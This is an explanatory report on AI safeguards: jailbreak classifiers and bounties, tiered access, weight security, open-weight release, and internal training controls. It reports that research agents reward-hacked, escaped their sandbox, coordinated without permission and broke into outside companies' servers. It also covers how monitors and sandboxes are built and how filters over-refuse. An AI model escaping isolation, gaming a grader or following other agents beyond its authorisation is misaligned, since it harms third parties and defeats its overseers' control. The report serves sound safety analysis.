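Developers test classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or other models try to defeat them. They worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. One answer is of little use to someone without expertise who wants to build a weapon, because they need many detailed answers and can't easily check which are right.

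Sharma and colleagues ran their first test as a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too impractical to use as a product.

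The researchers then built a version that would be acceptable to customers and tested it on thousands of jailbreak attempts of kinds missing from its training data. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, these tests were automated, and people can adapt when an attack fails. Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

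Cunningham and colleagues tested each of their designs with the same kind of bounty, using eight questions. They counted an attack as serious if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Serious attacks per million attempts | Share of customer requests refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
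|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in extra computing is the best supported of these results. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the last design at about 1%, compared with the roughly 20% that OpenAI accepts for monitoring its reinforcement learning. The evidence on robustness is weaker. The last design looks better than the two before it, but one more successful attack on it would have reversed the order. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

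A successful jailbreak can still make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. The difference suggests that a more skilful attack might reduce the model's ability less, so developers should not rely on this effect as a safeguard.

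Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. It also sets a goal of becoming better at finding jailbreaks in-house than its bounty participants. The policy does not guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong almost every time it flags a request if dangerous requests are rare enough. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 95 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 10,500 would be dangerous.

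Suppose a second filter of the same quality checks everything the first one flagged, and the company acts only on requests that both flag. If the second filter's mistakes are independent of the first's, it wrongly flags 0.1% of the million harmless requests, or about 1,000, and catches 95% of the 95 dangerous ones, or about 90.

| | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are real |
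|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |
| Two independent filters that must agree | about 90 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

A team of people could review about 1,090 alarms a day. In exchange, the company misses about ten dangerous requests a day instead of five.

In practice, two filters tend to make the same mistakes. If both have learned from similar data that questions about growing viruses are suspicious, a vaccine researcher who sets off the first will probably set off the second. If the second filter wrongly flagged half of the first one's 1 million false alarms, 500,000 would remain.

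Independence matters just as much when a company blocks a request that *either* filter flags. Two independent filters that each miss 5% of dangerous requests would together miss 0.25%, or one request every four days in this example. But attackers look for inputs that filters miss, and a method that defeats one filter may well defeat another with similar training. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on jailbreak attempts resembled a classifier's less than two classifiers' scores resembled each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A developer may therefore gain more by adding a weaker filter of a different kind than by adding a second copy of its best one.

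The same assumption affects estimates of how much classifiers reduce the danger. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the steps are independent, someone who needs ten such answers would get all of them about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But a universal jailbreak that works on the first question will probably work on the others, so the chance of getting all ten answers would be much higher.

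Anthropic's last design refused 0.05% of requests. At that rate, a billion requests a day would produce 500,000 refusals, presumably nearly all to honest customers. A company can't suspend that many accounts or report them to the police. It makes more sense to respond to a single alarm with something mild, such as an answer from a weaker model, and to suspend or report accounts only when evidence has built up.

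### Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted users

Cybersecurity requests are especially hard to filter because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. For example, a bank may have to hire someone to try to break into its systems to find out whether criminals could. In April 2026, Anthropic avoided this problem by giving its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. While access was still restricted, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

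On June 9, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that everyone could use Fable 5, but that its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had no such restrictions on cybersecurity. Before the launch, a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

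Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive against both models, and Anthropic suspended access to them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. The models returned around July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a good fix, but blocking a known technique is poor evidence that the safeguards will stop the next one. The episode also shows that a clean bounty provides little assurance, since 1,000 hours of attempts had not ruled out a technique serious enough to prompt export controls.

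Fable 5's classifiers also hindered honest users. They intervened in just under 5% of sessions, and Mowshowitz called them overeager in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Much of this was deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in its tests. People could now ask Fable about their lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so professional biologists still couldn't use it for much of their work.

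Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often in its coding tool. It describes this as a reduction in false positives, but part of the drop came from a rule change that let users ask Fable to find flaws in software, though not to write exploits for them. Interventions can fall because a filter has become more accurate, because the developer has decided to allow more, or for both reasons, and outsiders can't tell from the 60% figure how much each contributed.

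Since October, security professionals who need more than Fable allows have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
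| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations that can prove they do this work | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and for the two higher levels they must confirm that they carry out background checks. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level. It also generally keeps members' data to watch for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this. The limits on numbers and the strict login rules are justified because anyone who steals an approved account can use it to get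 around the filters.

Anthropic and the US government developed a separate programme for biologists, which lets vetted researchers use Mythos for professional work while the other safeguards stay on. By September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic kept the same division in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in both fields to apply for the less restricted version.

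OpenAI began a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to use its models for security work with fewer interruptions, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme.

The case for tiered access is strongest in cybersecurity. Once defenders find and fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix, so giving defenders access first can reduce the danger even if attackers later get equally good models. In biology, a vetted researcher's success doesn't prevent attacks as directly. The benefit is mostly the research itself, and a vetting mistake could do far more harm than in cybersecurity.

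A large American security firm with the right certificates can easily meet the requirements for access to a stronger model, while a small laboratory abroad may have to make do with a weaker one. Faster reviews and wider eligibility would make access easier without loosening the filters for everybody. A developer can set up such an access scheme alone, although it may lose customers to a competitor that vets users less strictly.

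### Misuse that developers have disclosed

The best-documented cases of misuse involve hacking. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In November 2025, it described an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people intervening at a few decision points. The company banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

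In both cases, the attackers got a good deal of help before Anthropic stopped them, because account monitoring needs some bad behaviour to detect. Anthropic has since extended its real-time classifiers to cover hacking. These might have blocked some of this activity earlier.

Companies also try to copy models by training a competing model on their answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts by developers in authoritarian countries, and that such operations often use thousands of fake accounts. It considers this a safety problem because the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Suspending accounts one at a time does little against operations of this size, so Anthropic has also changed how its software works to make copying harder.

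None of these disclosures describes harm large enough to meet even California's definition of a catastrophe. But they are weak evidence that serious misuse is rare, because a company can report only the misuse it detects, and it chooses what to publish. Anthropic bases its public case for its biology filters on tests of what its models can do and on a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active weapons programmes. It does not cite an attack that the filters stopped.

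## Protecting model weights from theft and deciding whether to release them

Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer's classifiers, identity checks and account bans don't apply. Refusal training stays in the weights, but a thief can remove it by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further, on examples of the answers it used to withhold. The developer can't patch or switch off the stolen copy, and probably can't see how anyone uses it.

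Theft is also much cheaper than training. RAND (2024), a research organisation that does much of its work on national security, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid these costs and need only the model's basic design, which the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also noted that a leading model had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and perhaps twice.

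Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's secrets because they take up terabytes and few employees need a full copy. The ideas behind a model are harder to contain because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out. A competitor with those ideas would still have to pay for its own training run.

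### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should usually stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. The table combines RAND's definitions with the team sizes and budgets in AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which draws on RAND's work.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
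| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees, in teams of about 10 | Access for few people, through software that makes copying difficult; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
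| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies, with about 100 people and up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware and software only from exceptionally reliable suppliers |

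The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the weights being large. Suppose they take up 2 terabytes, and the system that holds them can send out no more than 1 megabyte a second. Copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Customers who only need text would hardly be affected, since a megabyte holds more than 100,000 words. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little good and seriously interfere with legitimate work.

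These experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and a company could adopt every measure on them and still have its weights stolen.

### What the companies promise

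Google recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds, and gives its reasons.

| Ability | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and other adaptation could limit the harm |
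| Large-scale manipulation | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself in other ways |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could progress faster to more dangerous models, though the weights alone would be less useful without Google's other systems |
| Full automation of a research team's work | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable models |

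Google added Level 2+, which builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures, so a level indicates which attackers Google wants to stop rather than which measures it has in place.

The reasoning about weapons has a gap, because whoever steals a model may not be the one who uses it. A criminal group could steal a model for money and then sell or publish it, giving access to people who could never have broken into Google. Google may also accept weaker security than recommended if models with similar abilities are no better protected, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

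Anthropic calls its current package of protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. As Anthropic described it in 2025, the security standard is meant to protect against terrorists, organised criminals, corporate spies, many employees, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, nor about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected the standard to require 5–10% of its staff to work on security or closely related tasks, which is one of the few public figures for the staffing such protection needs.

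In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It thinks models that can help create novel biological weapons or automate AI research would probably need security at roughly SL4, but presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry. For automated research, Anthropic itself promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. The 2025 policy went further, requiring protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

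This difference started to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for automated research. According to Anthropic's own analysis, the industry now probably needs something like SL4. But its policy commits it to that standard only in special circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

OpenAI requires stronger security controls for models that reach its High level, but doesn't tie them to RAND's scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, criticised OpenAI for not committing to concrete measures or benchmarks, and Google for requiring only SL2 for dangerous biological abilities. Google has since raised this requirement to SL2+.

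### Which insiders count?

On May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in what it called "a minor revision". The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The new version also excluded every insider who has access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. It still covered employees without such access.

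Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that triggered ASL-3. In biology, it was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. In automated research, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

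Critics replied that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread, and that hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. The second objection is hard to answer because the standard still promises protection against organised criminals, and a criminal who controls an employee's account has that employee's access. RAND likewise says that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

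The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet the old one. No public evidence settles this. Anthropic later wrote that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible", but that is only weak evidence that it could have met the earlier, stricter version.

A later dispute showed how unclear the new wording was. Anthropic's models also run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which compete with it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that executives at these companies could give their own spies physical access to the machines. The standard covers corporate espionage, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

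Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that ASL-3 protections applied in full to cloud providers. Another employee said the scenario was out of scope, because the term "insiders" could include people at partner companies. Habryka thought this reading might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, but couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to "systems" rather than weights, and offered to push for clearer wording. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6%, but the exchange shows that even careful readers couldn't tell which attackers Anthropic had promised to stop.

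### The price of levels 4 and 5

No frontier developer appears to have publicly claimed SL4 or SL5. Companies generally don't publish their levels, partly because details could help attackers. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports of unauthorised use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and a leak of Claude source code. Neither was a theft of weights, but both are warning signs about developers' current security because they involved things Anthropic had meant to keep under control.

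RAND describes the burden of SL4 in terms of lost productivity rather than dollars. A developer would have to stop trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, which might mean changing how it sets up its data centres. Some experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Researchers who now work with the weights freely would have to use restricted tools, and would probably get less done.

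Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and need government help. Nevo doubts that companies would pay for them on their own, since they bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. Developers who wanted the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would therefore have to start planning buildings, hardware purchases and staffing now, even if they hadn't decided to use it.

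Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, said in a talk, *Security*, that the group aims to give American developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. It wants them to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warned that, without a change of course, SL5 would probably arrive only after AI had reached the thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's announcement in November suggests this warning was right. Detailed standards are also at an early stage. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included talks on standards for SL5 and SL3.

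In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. These facilities would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and restricted physical access. They could suit a government agency with a sensitive task, but not a company that serves millions of customers and updates its models every few weeks. They also wouldn't protect a model during training.

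### Publishing the weights on purpose

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the strongest open-weight models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025.

The case for releasing weights is strong for most models. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and a small business can adapt one cheaply. Independent researchers can study its internal workings without needing the developer's permission. Open release also leaves a few large companies with less control over who can use AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should compare open models with the tools people already have, and found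 existing research too weak to show how much extra risk open models create.

The case against releasing weights gets stronger as models become more dangerous. A developer can fix a mistake in a hosted model within days but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic noted that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the company's test for resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning easily removes safeguards. Like tiered access, releasing weights is easier to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders also benefit, than in biology.

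Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using reinforcement learning with web browsing for biology and security challenges in a coding environment for hacking. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its High level. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

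This is a much better test than checking whether the published model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker will remove the refusals. It also measures what the release adds, which is what Kapoor and colleagues asked about. But it depends on OpenAI's researchers having tried hard enough, and people will find better ways to train the model after its release.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

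A developer that plans to publish a model can try to keep it from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. A quick filter flagged training documents that contained suspicious terms, and a classifier then examined the flagged documents. The researchers removed those that seemed to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

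They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The models still substantially resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. Earlier methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The difference makes sense because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, while a model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge.

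The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could get around much of the protection. They were also far smaller than frontier models, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering is less promising for cyberattacks, because a model that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what it needs to attack software.

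Anthropic found a smaller effect in a separate experiment in 2025. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). The model did about as well as before on harmless tasks, which supports the idea that filtering can be precise, but it still had some knowledge of these weapons.

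Filters will also miss some dangerous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tests a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a set of weights that the developer can delete before release. During training, documents labelled as dangerous change only those weights. The model tends to use the same weights for unlabelled documents on the same subject, so the method can tolerate some labelling errors. The test used a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with an earlier method that removes knowledge after training. Nobody has shown publicly that this works in a frontier model.

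Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported that a model trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that modest changes to the attack could defeat this defense. An attacker can try many settings in private and needs only one to work. Tamper resistance may make misuse harder, but it is not yet good enough to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without it.

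Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but staged release lets a developer look for problems first and stop if it finds any. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. A developer today could first offer a model only on its own servers, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if neither step revealed serious problems.

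### A lead of months

Open models are close behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed by about a year. In October 2025, using a combined index of many benchmarks, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The gap was still only months in late 2026. These estimates measure general ability, and the lag could be longer for specific abilities, such as giving practical help in a biology laboratory.

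Even so, a short lag before open models catch up limits what weight security can achieve. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated an ability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more people have a reason to acquire it. If SL4 keeps a model safe from theft but an open model matches it six months later, the security has delayed access to the model's abilities by six months. Defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare vaccines. The delay is most valuable for a model that automates AI research, because a thief could use those months to build something more capable.

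## Safeguards during training and inside the company

A model can endanger its developer even if its weights are secure from theft. Long before release, a frontier model writes and runs code on the developer's computers, first during training and testing and then for employees.

### How the policies moved inward

Early policies focused on release because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, but they also addressed development to some extent. In an update for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said that its first framework scored the risk that remained after safeguards. The company could release a model that scored "medium" or lower and continue developing one that scored "high" or lower, so the limit on development applied only to the most extreme level of risk.

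This made sense while an unreleased model mostly produced text for researchers to read, but it makes less sense for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model that its employees had been using. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying, which could lead it to find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings. OpenAI took the model away from its staff for more testing, although this slowed their work. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but warned that a company that only patches each problem as it appears will face a much bigger one later.

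Research with AI models can be riskier than ordinary use, because the models may not have finished their safety training and researchers sometimes run them on a scale that no customer does. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

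California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have, to find out what they could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage.

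The agents escaped their isolated environment, communicated with one another without permission and searched online for solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

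Nobody had told the agents to attack either company. OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. During one of the research model's training runs, increasingly elaborate cheating had become more common, and the training had rewarded it. The test then gave the agents a strong reason to cheat, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. They also adopted goals from each other. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation, then went ahead after another agent told it to. A few agents refused to take part.

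Much of this cheating could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found them, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days.

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after a security alert on June 27, on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On July 5, a security team responded to an outage the agents had caused. The team fixed what it had found and the tests resumed, because its leaders didn't know about the earlier observations or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI uncovered the full activity only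 after another alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no person directed. It also found that its existing safeguards would have helped. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It said its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

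The second finding probably overstates somewhat how well the monitors work. OpenAI improved their ability to recognise this behaviour while it investigated the incident, and a system tuned on one escape should be good at spotting that escape. The first finding points to a harder problem. Good elicitation requires testers to remove such safeguards, so the more seriously a developer takes elicitation, the more it has to rely on protections outside the model.

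### Training models to stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) groups the company's safeguards into alignment, security measures and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to make a model less likely to attempt harmful actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that cheats successfully gets the same reward as one that does the work. OpenAI is adding graders that also examine how the model completed the task. They reward it for recognising that a task is broken or impossible, and for asking for clarification or stopping when it should.

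OpenAI is also building training tasks in which a model should distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over it. Other tasks are meant to teach a model to keep to its original permissions throughout a long job, even if it finds a password or meets a persuasive agent. All of these lessons come directly from the incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the next one may look different, and says it is mainly looking for methods that also work on kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

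A well-aligned model would be safer everywhere, including on computers its developer doesn't control. But a grader can reward only the behaviour it detects, so a model under pressure to avoid penalties might learn to cheat less visibly. Astra's refusal to attack the surrounding systems in OpenAI's later tests is encouraging, but a model that behaves well in tests may not do so elsewhere. By November, OpenAI held that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

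### Isolating the systems where models run

Isolation limits what a misbehaving model can reach. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, which it calls the responsible approach. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates its work from the real machine, and network controls cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI designed these controls so that a model that breaks through one still can't get online. The fullest press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

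OpenAI has its strongest models continuously attack the barriers in its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists what the models found, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. The attacks are meant to find such holes, and the results show that a barrier can have holes even when it looks sound to the engineers who built it.

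The main drawback of isolation is delay rather than the extra computing it requires. OpenAI had to check research jobs one at a time before restarting them, and it removed shared services that had made its researchers' work easier. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. This was sensible because a pause that also stopped safety work would leave the company no better prepared when it ended.

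### Monitoring every step

In March 2026, OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how another model reviewed each session after it ended and passed suspicious cases to people. Such reviews can reveal patterns of bad behaviour, but they can't stop an agent during a session. OpenAI also monitored many of its reinforcement learning runs, though not the tests behind the Hugging Face incident.

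The system OpenAI described in August works in stages, like the filters for customers. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they detect something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

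OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% overhead covers only the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing used to run a model rather than to adjust its weights. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt every task. If monitored inference made up half of a company's total computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI says the overhead varies considerably between kinds of work, so other developers can't assume the same figure applies to them.

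For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Beyond the 30 minutes allowed for raising the alert, these teams have another 30 to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing. Under the earlier practice, staff could see a warning, remain unsure what it meant and let the test continue, as they did in June.

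### Two pauses

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned frontier run, and in the meantime researchers did smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the new safeguards.

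Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company said the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It also paused because it had found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic did not pause its training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

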